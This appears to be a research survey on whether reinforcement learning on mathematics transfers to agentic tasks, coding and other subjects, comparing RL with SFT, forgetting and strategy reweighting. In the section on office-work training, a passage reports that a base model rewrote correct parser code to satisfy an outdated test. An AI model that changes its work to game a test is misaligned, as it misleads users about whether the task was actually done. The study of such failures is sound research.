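Training on judging made Qwen better at acting on all four tests. Olmo improved much less, and did not improve on WebShop. On ALFWorld, Qwen gained about a third as much from judging as from imitation in familiar settings, and about half as much in unfamiliar ones. On ScienceWorld, both models gained more from judging than from imitation. Qwen's ALFWorld scores varied by about 8 points between training runs, so its 12-point gain there is not very reliable.

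Some skill seems to transfer from answering written questions to acting in an environment. But the questions were about the same environments in which the models later acted, and experts had supplied the answers, two advantages that competition mathematics lacks.

### A Python interpreter and nothing but mathematics

The best evidence on tools comes from *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025). The team used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, some of them from DeepScaleR. During each attempt, the model could write Python code, read the output and continue reasoning, for up to 5 rounds at first and up to 10 later.

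The models, still with the interpreter, were then tested on other subjects using GPQA; TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem from mathematics, physics, finance or engineering; and a held-out part of WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects. In one chemistry problem, the model has to find the equilibrium pressure of nitric oxide. It writes a few lines of code to compute the pressures of all three gases in the reaction and the equilibrium constant they imply, which it can compare with the constant given in the question.

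| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained, no tool | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 51.9 | 1.1 |
| 7B, untrained, with interpreter | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 18.0 | 0.6 |
| 7B, after mathematics RL with interpreter | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 36.7 |
| 32B, untrained, no tool | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| 32B, untrained, with interpreter | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 5.0 |
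| 32B, after mathematics RL with interpreter | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 56.7 |

Giving an untrained model the interpreter lowered its score on nearly every test. After RL on mathematics, both models did better with the interpreter than the untrained models did with or without it. On the three tests outside the training set, the average gain over the untrained model without a tool was 8.5 points for the 7B model and 10.2 for the 32B model. In an exploratory comparison on WebInstruct, the trained model had more exchanges with the interpreter and wrote shorter replies in physics, biology, business and philosophy, as it did in mathematics.

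Philosophy questions rarely need Python, so an improvement there suggests that some of the gain comes from better-organized answers rather than from computation.

#### What the interface contributed

Chen and colleagues credit much of the transfer to the way they connected the model to its tools. Their design has three parts.

The model must finish by calling a special "answer" tool with the final result in a box. The same call works for both a geometry problem and a biology question, and it unambiguously marks the end of the attempt for the program.

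The reward is the sum of two scores. The answer scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the tool call scores +1 if its form is valid, 0 if it has minor faults and −1 if it is unusable. Early in training, when nearly all answers are wrong, the model still gets a useful signal about form.

A fixed prompt template puts thinking, tool calls and tool outputs in separate tags. During training, the share of well-formed calls rose from 0.3 to 1.0 for a model that started without instruction training, and the average number of rounds rose from 1.6 to 4.

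The team measured each part's contribution by removing one part at a time and retraining. The last row repeats the result for the untrained model without a tool.

| Version | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, WebInstruct | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 50.5 | 73.6 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| Without the answer tool | 39.7 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Without the two-part reward | 37.5 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
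| Without the template | 37.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Untrained, no tool | 3.2 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 68.5 |

Removing a part of the interface lowered scores by 9 to 14 points on AIME 2024 and by about the same amount on WebInstruct. The interface therefore helped the models learn in mathematics as much as elsewhere, although the paper describes the losses as particularly large outside mathematics.

Models trained without the two-part reward scored more than ten times as high on AIME as untrained models, but were level with them on WebInstruct. For a developer who wants mathematical skill without the rest, this is more interesting than the headline result. It is also consistent with the explanation that some of the gains in other subjects came from learning to call the tool properly and submit an answer that the scorer could read.

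However, three earlier methods for RL with an interpreter on mathematics worked nearly as well. With 7B models, they scored between 65.7 and 70.7 on WebInstruct, compared with 73.6 for the full design.

Two weaknesses make the size of the gains uncertain. The paper describes the untrained models as instruction-trained but the trained ones as starting from pretrained models, so the rows may not compare the same weights before and after training. The 51.9% on MATH500 is also low for an instruction-trained Qwen2.5 of that size, which scored 72.8% in the survey by Huan and colleagues. The second weakness is that the paper has no run on the same problems without the interpreter, so the tool's share of the improvement is unknown. Math-only RL without tools also raised GPQA scores for Qwen3-14B-Base.

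*rStar2-Agent* (2025) gave a 14-billion-weight model a light round of SFT on tool formatting and instruction following, then RL with tools on mathematics alone. It reports better reasoning in other domains and no effect on unrelated general tasks. It also reports that the model beat DeepSeek-V3 on most of the general tests, but this doesn't measure transfer because the two models had different pretraining.

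These experiments all changed the subject matter but kept the same tool, so the models never had to call an unfamiliar one. Their calls also had no lasting consequences, because a model can rewrite Python code that fails. Cheng and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar tools after math-only RL without an interpreter, and Qwen's score fell by 8 points while Gemma's rose by 9.

### The same problem inside a web page

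Amazon's *Portable Reasoning*, an undated company post about training web agents, describes a test in which a model had to read ordinary test questions on a web page, click into an input box, type the answer and submit it. The post gives no scores, but it reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was high in plain text and collapsed on the web page. There was also a substantial gap on MATH, a set of competition problems. On the web page, the model would say that there was an input field and that it would type the answer there, but do little or no working.

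The researchers then ran RL on the MATH training problems posed in web pages, rewarding the model only for submitting a correct answer. After about one pass through a few thousand questions, the gap between its performance on plain-text and web-page questions was much smaller. The model also improved on web-page versions of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test covering history, law, medicine and other subjects.

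That is transfer across subjects, but the interface again stayed the same. Every MMLU page requires the same routine of reading, clicking, typing and submitting, so the model may have learned to think before typing, which would help with any question presented that way. Amazon offers a similar explanation, that pretraining taught the model to reason, later fine-tuning for efficient agents encouraged short procedural replies, and RL brought the reasoning back.

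The post also describes better behavior on real web tasks. In one, the agent had to count the reviews that contained a particular word. An agent trained directly on web tasks scrolled aimlessly and ended with an error, while one that had reasoning RL before its web-task training went to the right part of the page and refined its search. But the reasoning stage mixed competition mathematics with coding, charts, tables and science questions, so the example is poor evidence about mathematics in particular.

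#### Knowing the task and working the controls

The collapse on web pages suggests that an agent's score depends on two kinds of competence, and that a model can have one without the other. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) separated them experimentally in *Learning What vs. Learning How*. A model acts through a harness, the program that defines its instructions, the format of its actions and the feedback it receives. They call knowledge of how to solve a task "task competence" and the ability to act through a particular harness "interface competence".

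Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, completed 36.1% of the patient-record tasks in MedAgentBench under one harness and 3.7% under another, with no change to its weights. A single agentic score can therefore badly understate a model's abilities.

The most informative experiment used a multi-turn function-calling test. The team trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on successful attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. When those attempts came through other harnesses, the student's score under the target harness dropped from 44.6% to 8.5%. A second set of training examples came through the target harness, but their instructions spelled out every operation, so they gave the student practice in using the harness and almost no practice in solving problems. Training on these examples alone produced a score of 32.5%. Training on both kinds produced 58.8%, about as good as training on all three of the study's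 main harnesses. The knowledge had carried over from the other harnesses, but the student couldn't use it until it had practised using the target harness.

SFT through one harness could also sharply reduce success through another. After SFT on the model's native function-call format, success with an alternative format fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. Lee and colleagues found no comparable damage after GRPO and concluded that RL is more robust. However, they ran GRPO on MedAgentBench and Reasoning Gym, but not on the function-calling test where SFT did its worst damage. They started from the untrained model and used one harness for each benchmark. GRPO changed scores on the other training harnesses by between 0 and +4 points. SFT through the same two harnesses did no clear damage either. Its largest loss on another training harness was about 6 points, within the margin of error, and one score on the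 easier Reasoning Gym tasks rose from 25.7% to 40.2%. The results are compatible with RL being safer but don't establish it.

Lee and colleagues did not train on mathematics, but their distinction still matters when interpreting a low agentic score after math-only RL. The model may lack the ability, or it may only lack practice with the controls, and the two cases call for very different amounts of further training. Amazon closed most of its gap with a few thousand questions, so if a developer counts on a mathematical system's clumsiness with web pages to keep it narrow, others can remove that limit with little training.

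### Reasoning data without tool data

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how Yandex ended the pretraining of an open model with a stage of difficult material, including long worked solutions in mathematics and competitive programming, but at first no tool use. The developers then gave this model and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model the same supervised training for agent tasks. Their own model did substantially worse on most of the agentic benchmarks. Adding records of tool use to the pretraining closed much of the gap, and on some tasks the new version matched or beat Qwen. It also trained more stably in a later round of RLVR and reached a higher level.

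This was imitation of written solutions, not reinforcement learning, and the two companies' models differ in far more than tool data. The report gives no scores for the comparison, but it does give scores for Yandex's model before and after the final version of the stage, which included tool use. Both versions of the model went through the same supervised training for agent tasks before the tests.

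| Benchmark | What the model does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calls functions correctly | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Tau2 | Serves a simulated customer, using tools | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Plans a trip under constraints | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| VitaBench | Completes everyday service tasks | 15.7 | 23.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real repositories | 31.0 | 54.2 |

The gains are smallest on tests that mostly check the form of a tool call and largest in software engineering, where the score rose 23 points. In separate experiments, adding software-engineering records raised Yandex's SWE score by only 3 points and its score on an internal version of the test by 7. If those figures carry over to the full run, most of the 23-point rise came from other parts of the stage, and the mathematics and programming solutions are obvious candidates. The report may well be right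 that reasoning data alone are insufficient for agents, but its results hint that such data contribute a good deal once a model has learned to use tools.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would train a model with math-only RL and compare its scores on a long agentic benchmark, such as SWE-Bench Pro, before and after. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although a short search could easily miss one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but its training problems included bug fixes from real software projects, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of math training.

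*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to testing this transfer. It trained models by RL on mathematics, with games added in some runs, and then tested them on ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. On written reasoning tests, mathematics accounted for most of the improvement over the base model, and the games added a little more. On ALFWorld and WebShop, the best of the four training configurations combined mathematics with rewards for individual steps in several interactive environments. The paper attributes this result to the step rewards, so the result doesn't show the effect of mathematics alone. Even the best run rarely completed a WebShop purchase exactly as requested, though the models earned more partial credit because they got further before going wrong.

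The missing experiment would not be hard to set up, because AceReason-Nemotron already produced models from just before and just after a long stage of math-only RL. Both versions would need the same short training with the test's controls, as Yandex gave its two versions. Otherwise the test might only measure unfamiliarity with the harness. The models would also have to be capable enough for a change to show, since a small model that failed every long task both before and after RL would provide no useful evidence.

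### Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks

Without a direct test of whether RL on mathematics improves agentic ability, the next best evidence is whether RL on one kind of agentic task improves performance on another. Two agentic tasks have more in common with each other than either has with a competition problem, so if skills don't transfer between them, we should expect only modest transfer from mathematics.

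*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that RL helps agents break down complex tasks, coordinate reasoning with action and adapt to feedback. But according to Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, much of the reported evidence that RL generalizes comes from testing agents on new tasks of the kind they trained on. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments for 150 steps of GRPO and measured its success in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (the same kind of laboratory simulation as ScienceWorld) and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting stuck.

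The base model hardly ever succeeded in two of the environments, so the team first gave it preparatory training. The table shows success rates for the more thoroughly prepared of two starting points. Each row after the first is a separate run.

| Environment used for RL | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
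| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

With one starting point, every run improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all the others. With the other starting point, four of six scores in unfamiliar environments fell and two rose slightly. Training on household chores cut success in online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%.

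Surface similarity between environments did not predict the losses. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm to the other skills than training on ALFWorld, which resembles SciWorld much more closely. Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better when the environment presents a lot of text to sift through and requires long sequences of actions. To test the effect of the text, they added irrelevant sentences to the environment's descriptions during training. This usually reduced the losses, but 14 of the 15 scores in unfamiliar environments were still lower than before training. They call their evidence indicative, not conclusive, because they studied only four environments.

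Step-by-step reasoning made the largest difference. When the model trained on ALFWorld wrote out its reasoning before each action, it still succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks. When it was trained and tested without reasoning, it succeeded on 1.0%, although its success in ALFWorld remained high. The team's explanation is that a model acting without reasoning can master one environment through shallow patterns that don't work elsewhere. If so, mathematics has one advantage as a training subject for agents, because it rewards the kind of long reasoning that reduced the loss on WebShop. This is a conjecture, since the study included no mathematics.

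#### Broader training and a larger model

Broader agentic training has had much better results. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, RL on coding with tools raised scores on all six agentic tests. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* reported transfer to a different occupation, but its details make the result hard to interpret.

The 363 training tasks came from 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management, and successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. A program checked the final state of the files and services against several criteria. The base model rarely got far enough to earn a reward, so before RL the team used SFT on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. The published scores compare the model before both stages with the model after both.

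| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| BFCL-V4 (function calling) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |

The percentages correspond to about 150 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved before training and 192 after, a net gain of 42. Since the team counted 77 newly solved tasks, the trained model must also have failed around 35 that the base model had solved. A split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.0001 on a sign test), so the trained model is almost certainly better than the base model. One training run can't show whether a second would produce the same gain.

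After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and reread less material. Its average patch added 111.7 lines, down from 415.5. In one task, the model had to make a parser preserve certain control characters. Both the base and trained models first wrote the parser correctly, then ran into an old test that required the previous behavior. The base model changed its correct code to pass the old test, while the trained model kept to the request. The team chose its illustrative cases from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they don't show how common each improvement was.

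The authors suggest that the training made the model better at applying knowledge it already had from pretraining. The office tasks contained no code repositories, so the model is very unlikely to have learned repository-specific facts from them. This resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding about mathematics and contest programming, that RL made Qwen more likely to solve problems it was already capable of solving.

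Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that training on expensive office tasks improves performance on other tasks. The authors acknowledge the main gaps. They trained one model once, had no comparison group that spent the same budget on software tasks, and did not separate the effects of RL from those of copying Kimi.

Three differences could explain why training on office work helped with software while training on household chores hurt shopping. The Surge model was 15 times larger, it learned from dozens of kinds of task instead of one, and it began by imitating a much stronger model. The breadth of the training seems most likely to matter, because a trick that works only in ALFWorld is rewarded every time, while one specific to a single spreadsheet tool earns little reward across 27 categories. Most math-only RL is similarly narrow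 in subject, although its problems vary much more than household chores do.

### From household chores to mathematics

Training on agentic tasks may also improve mathematical and scientific reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond after it had gone through the judging stage on ALFWorld alone. It had the highest average score of the models they compared, ahead of the original Qwen3-8B, although the added training contained no mathematics or science. The gains were modest, at most 7 points.

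The authors take this as evidence that comparing actions teaches a general skill of judgement. But the training may have done something less specific. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, RL on ordinary chat requests raised MATH500 scores about as much as RL on mathematics did. Perhaps almost any reward for reasoning carefully and then committing to an answer raises written test scores by a few points, whether the questions are about algebra or about which cupboard to open.

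## Why mathematical training carries over or causes forgetting

Transfer has several possible explanations. Almost any reward for careful reasoning may raise test scores a little. RL may disturb a model less than SFT does, so the model keeps more of its skills. RL may also change which of its existing strategies the model picks, or add strategies it lacked. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they make different predictions, and published data already count against the simplest versions of some.

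### How far training moves the model

Huan and colleagues measured how far training shifted the hidden states of the models in their paired experiment. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a token at a given layer. They ran the same questions through each model before and after training, then reduced the hidden states at each layer to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They averaged over the layers to get one central point for the model before training and one for the model after, and took the distance between the two points as the size of the shift.

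| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 |

On mathematics, SFT moved the hidden states more than twice as far as RL did. The team concludes that RL keeps the model's internal features stable and that the drift under SFT explains the forgetting.

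The last column doesn't fit that conclusion well. SFT did most of its damage on tasks that need little reasoning. On those tasks, the RL model and the thinking-mode SFT model shifted by almost the same amount, but only the SFT model got worse at following instructions. The non-thinking SFT model shifted three times as far as the thinking one, but its IFEval score fell by about as much. Alibaba's finished model shifted the most and followed instructions best, so the size of a shift alone doesn't measure damage.

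KL divergence, a second measure based on the models' outputs, tracks forgetting better. It compares two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when they are identical. The non-thinking SFT model diverged from the base model by 0.372 on MATH500 and 0.283 on IFEval, while the RL model diverged by 0.084 and 0.019. SFT's divergence was about four times as large as RL's on mathematics and fifteen times as large on instruction following, where SFT did far more harm.

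Huan and colleagues also had each trained model write answers and then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. On average, a token in the RL model's answers sat about one place lower in the base model's ranking, compared with 10.6 places for the non-thinking SFT model. One example prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's reply had changed rank, including the brackets and the word "formally". In the thinking-mode SFT model's reply, 158 had changed, including words of deliberation such as "Hmm", "Alternatively" and a long run of "Wait". The SFT model's reply was presumably much longer, which gives more tokens a chance to shift, so the raw counts overstate the difference.

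Small changes to the model might explain why RL causes less forgetting, but they can't explain why it improves other skills. A model that training left unchanged would have a divergence of zero and forget nothing, but it wouldn't get better at programming.

### Whose text the model learns from

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) argues that online RL is inherently biased toward solutions to a new task that stay close to the original model. According to a summary by Cheng and colleagues, *Retaining by Doing* (2026) identifies on-policy data as a major factor in RL's resistance to forgetting.

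Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, partly tested whether SFT also transfers when a model imitates its own writing. They ran math-only RL on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-weight model that uses about 3 billion of its weights at a time, with 3,000 problems, and saved every attempt. They then continued training with SFT on the attempts that had reached the right answer. One version imitated all 35,700 of these. The other, called ROSS, used 27,848 and imitated only the passages that another language model had judged sound.

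The paper measures gains outside mathematics relative to the end of the RL run, but the table below starts from the base model, whose scores are also in the paper's main results. LCB Gen is the code-writing part of LiveCodeBench, OJBench consists of programming-contest problems, and IFBench tests instruction following. The mathematics column averages three competition sets.

| Stage | Mathematics | LCB Gen | OJBench | IFBench |
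|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.8 | 57.2 | 22.2 | 34.1 |
| After math-only RL | 75.2 | 56.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| Then SFT on selected passages | 77.0 | 59.0 | 29.5 | 34.6 |
| Then SFT on all successful attempts | 76.0 | 60.8 | 30.0 | 36.8 |

RL alone transferred little here, improving the score on only one of the three tests outside mathematics. SFT on the model's own successful solutions then raised all three scores above the base model's. The simpler version of SFT, which also trained on the model's detours and corrected mistakes, did best outside mathematics. The selective version raised the score on a multi-turn test of tool use from 44.1% to 45.6%.

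This is good evidence that SFT on mathematics doesn't have to damage other skills, but weaker evidence that the source of the text determines whether it does. The team didn't run the same SFT on another model's solutions, and their peak learning rate was less than a tenth of the one in the paired experiments (0.000004 against 0.00005). The lower learning rate might have protected the model regardless of who wrote the text.

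Zhang and colleagues also ran the selective SFT on the base model, skipping the RL updates. The resulting model reached 77.1% in mathematics, about the same as the version trained from the RL model, so the saved text was enough to reproduce the mathematical gain. The paper doesn't report this model's programming or instruction-following scores, which would be the clearest test of whether a model's own text is also enough for transfer.

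### Choosing among strategies the model already has

Cheng and colleagues offer the most explicit theory, and it covers both transfer and forgetting. They treat an answer as two steps. The model first picks a strategy *z* for the problem *x*, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out to produce an answer *y*:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\;\pi_w(y \mid x, z)$$

Training on one problem affects another through their feature overlap *c*, a number that expresses how similarly the model represents the two. For a new problem *x′*, take each strategy in turn and add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which it works. The strategies with the highest total form a set *S*. Let *M* be the set of strategies that work on the new problem, and π₀ the base model's probabilities. If RL runs to its limit with a vanishingly small penalty for drifting from the base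 model, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

$$P_{\text{RL}} = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M \mid x')}{\pi_0(S \mid x')}$$

In other words, RL discards every strategy outside *S* and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest.

Suppose a base model uses enumeration with probability 0.5, algebra with 0.3 and binary search with 0.2. If RL rewards only algebra and binary search, and rewards them equally, enumeration disappears and the other two grow to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the base model is instead trained with SFT on a teacher model's solutions to the same problems, and the teacher always uses algebra, the base model learns to use only algebra. The table gives the chance of picking a working strategy on four kinds of new problem.

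| Strategies that work on the new problem | Base model | After RL | After SFT on algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search only | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Enumeration only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Algebra only | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Enumeration or algebra | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The same RL run doubles the success rate on one kind of problem and reduces it to zero on another, so transfer and forgetting need not have separate causes. SFT beats RL on problems that fit the teacher's strategy but fails completely on those that don't. As a real example of SFT's advantage, Cheng and colleagues note that it raised Qwen's score on GPQA's science questions more than RL did.

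The theory may also explain why SFT on a model's own successes might behave like RL. On the training problems in the example, 60% of the base model's successful attempts would use algebra and 40% would use binary search. A model that imitated those attempts exactly would have the same mix as the RL model.

The figures in the table assume the model carries out its chosen strategy perfectly. If it got binary search right only half the time, success would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 instead. The theory also assumes that training doesn't improve execution on the new problem, so all the transfer comes from better choices of strategy.

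#### How much the theory can explain

Real runs stop well before the limit, and the change in each strategy's probability on a training problem then carries over to the new problem according to their overlap. The smaller the overlap, the less carries over, and with zero overlap nothing does. Suppose training has cut enumeration from 0.5 to 0.2 on a training problem and raised the other two strategies to 0.48 and 0.32, so the three probabilities have changed by factors of 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6. On a new problem with the same starting preferences and an overlap of 0.5, each factor is replaced by its square root, and after rescaling the probabilities are about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Binary search has become more likely, but the model still uses enumeration a third of the time.

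The contrast between RL and SFT depends on this incompleteness more than the headline result suggests. If RL ran to its limit, only strategies tied for the highest total would survive. If algebra worked on one more training problem than binary search, with equal overlaps, RL would eventually drop binary search too and end up where SFT on algebra did. With no drift penalty, the theory predicts that the model collapses onto the working strategy it favoured at the start, which is again algebra. Chen and colleagues used no such penalty for AceReason-Nemotron and still saw transfer to programming, so stopping early is probably a large part of what preserves alternative strategies.

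They also found that a model can quickly lose much of the variety that RL needs. In early runs, they made two or four updates from each batch of attempts instead of one. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, collapsed within about 100 steps. Making a single update per batch prevented this.

The theory's weakest point is that it depends on the overlaps and the list of working strategies, and Cheng and colleagues measure neither in a real model. Almost any pattern of gains and losses would fit some choice of the two. The team reasonably claims only that its results match the theory's qualitative predictions. A stronger test would estimate the overlaps first and then predict which benchmarks would fall.

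### What changed in the written solutions

Cheng and colleagues checked whether math-only RL changes the strategies a model uses. They took 240 questions from three mathematics sets, two programming sets and GPQA, and collected 16 answers to each from Qwen3-14B-Base and from the same model after math-only RL. A language model described the main strategy in each answer, then grouped the descriptions without information about which model had written the answer or whether it was correct. A second model checked the labels.

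The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question and the RL model used 2.66, a fall of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). The number fell on all six benchmarks, and most on the two programming ones, although the training contained no programming. This is the most direct evidence that mathematical training changes how a model approaches other subjects.

One LiveCodeBench question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a given number of positions apart. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight kept a sorted list and used binary search to find neighbouring values, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 used binary search. The study doesn't show whether the discarded strategies were bad, because its labels don't record correctness. For this question, though, nested loops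 are the slow approach, so dropping them would help on a test with a time limit.

Some of the RL model's strategies also seemed to be new. Of its 3,840 answers, 487 (12.7%) used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used binary search.

The base model may already have used binary search occasionally. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. For the question where binary search went from none to 11, the base model's rate of using it could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The 12.7% also lacks a baseline. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would contain some strategies that the first batch lacked, and the study doesn't report how many.

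### New ability or more reliable old ability

Sampling far more than 16 answers gives a better test of which problems a model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that base models outperform their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. But *ProRL* (2025), which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reported that prolonged RL broadens the set of problems a model can solve.

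Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model. After math-only RL, Qwen's Pass@1024 fell on AIME 2024 and rose on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets. The scores with fewer attempts are more informative than Pass@1024. The table shows the RL model's lead over the base model, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
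|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +14.1 | +5.0 | +2.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | +17.8 | +21.9 | +15.8 | +8.1 | +3.0 | −6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | +12.0 | +13.8 | +18.0 | +18.6 | +12.2 | +6.7 |
| CodeContests | +6.1 | +4.5 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| BoxNet | +6.1 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.7 | +10.4 | +17.0 |

The lead shrinks steadily to almost nothing on CodeContests, as expected if RL only made an existing skill more reliable, but on BoxNet it doesn't shrink and is widest at 1,024 attempts.

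The AIME results at the highest numbers of attempts deserve little weight. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The base model's few successes on the two AIME 2024 problems that only it solved are close to what guessing would produce. Cheng and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern, finding that comparisons at many attempts can change when the reasoning is graded as well as the final answer. The result is more convincing for one of the two AIME 2025 problems that only the RL model solved. That problem asks for the area of a region, and the RL model solved it 24 times while the base model never did.

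Guessing doesn't help on BoxNet, where a program checks the whole plan. The evidence that RL widened Gemma's coverage is strong. After RL, Gemma solved 14 more of the 100 problems and lost none, which would have a probability of about 0.0001 if gains and losses were equally likely. But Gemma also became less reliable, producing 2,819 fewer correct plans on the 16 problems it had solved before and gaining only 1,011 on the new ones.

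Most of those 1,011 successes came from one problem, in which the model has to deliver a red, a blue and a green box, moving the blue one to a neighbouring square first. The base Gemma model failed all 1,024 times, and the RL model succeeded 749 times. The other 13 new problems averaged about 20 successes each, or 2% of attempts, so the RL model solves most of the newly covered problems only rarely.

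RL's gain on the three-box problem could be a case of reweighting if the base model nearly always made the same mistake. The base model failed all 1,024 attempts, so its success rate is below about 0.29%, again at 95% confidence. To reach 73% by discarding strategies alone, RL would have had to discard the strategies behind at least 99.6% of the base model's answers. In the one pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compare, the base model's plan delivered the red box and stopped. Learning to finish the list of deliveries may be a new planning skill or just a new habit of completing what the prompt asks.

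#### When coverage should grow or shrink

Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting can raise or lower Pass@N. The base model's Pass@1024 is more than 5 points higher than the RL model's if RL removes every working strategy on at least 10% of a benchmark's problems and the base model succeeds on more than 0.36% of attempts for all but 2.5% of the problems. Conversely, the RL model leads by more than 2.5 points if the base model's success rate is at most 0.024% on at least 10% of the problems and the RL model's exceeds 0.36% on all but 2.5%.

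Whether mathematical training carries over or causes forgetting therefore depends on the problems that a model almost never solves. Average accuracy on a single attempt is a poor measure of performance on these problems, which may be why studies with different benchmarks have reached opposite conclusions.

The proof shows that wider coverage doesn't prove that RL added a new ability. It leaves open whether RL can add one, because it assumes a fixed library of strategies that the base model already uses with some probability, with no way for new ones to arise. To settle that question, someone would have to find a strategy that the base model can't carry out even when the prompt describes it. If the base model can follow the description, RL only had to teach it when to use the strategy.

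The models in *ROSS* were also able to solve mathematics training problems that they did not solve reliably. After RL, the model solved 97 of 98 very hard training problems within 32 attempts, but only 37.7% of single attempts succeeded. RL can also make a model lose a rare solution in the subject it trains on. *ROSS* sampled eight answers to one problem at each of five points in training, and 1, 3, 2, 0 and 0 of them were correct. In one early answer, the model first reached 1,024, then noticed a constraint it had missed and corrected the result to 1,007. A later answer stopped at 1,024. *ROSS* chose this problem as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen.

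### Why programming improves

After mathematical training, Chen and colleagues' models improved on every LiveCodeBench topic, including non-mathematical ones such as string handling. Shared subject matter is the simplest explanation for transfer to code, but it can't account for all of this gain.

The paired experiments also count against shared topics as the main cause, since SFT made Qwen better at mathematics and worse at programming.

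The rival account is that RL teaches more careful working, which helps in any subject. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible mechanism in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. They measured the entropy at each token in 1,024 solutions that a small reasoning model wrote during mathematical training. High-entropy tokens, where the model had several plausible continuations, were mostly words that steer the reasoning, while low-entropy tokens were mostly facts or the ends of words already begun. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that RL mainly improves the steering, such as reflection and planning, and leaves factual memory and basic skills such as arithmetic largely unchanged.

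The words that guide reasoning in a proof also guide it in a program, so this account would predict gains across all programming topics. It would also explain why scores on medical exam questions, which depend on facts, barely moved in the surveys of released models. Similarly, Huan and colleagues found that logical words such as "But" and "So" stood out among the tokens that RL on mathematics had shifted most, while SFT had shifted many words irrelevant to the task.

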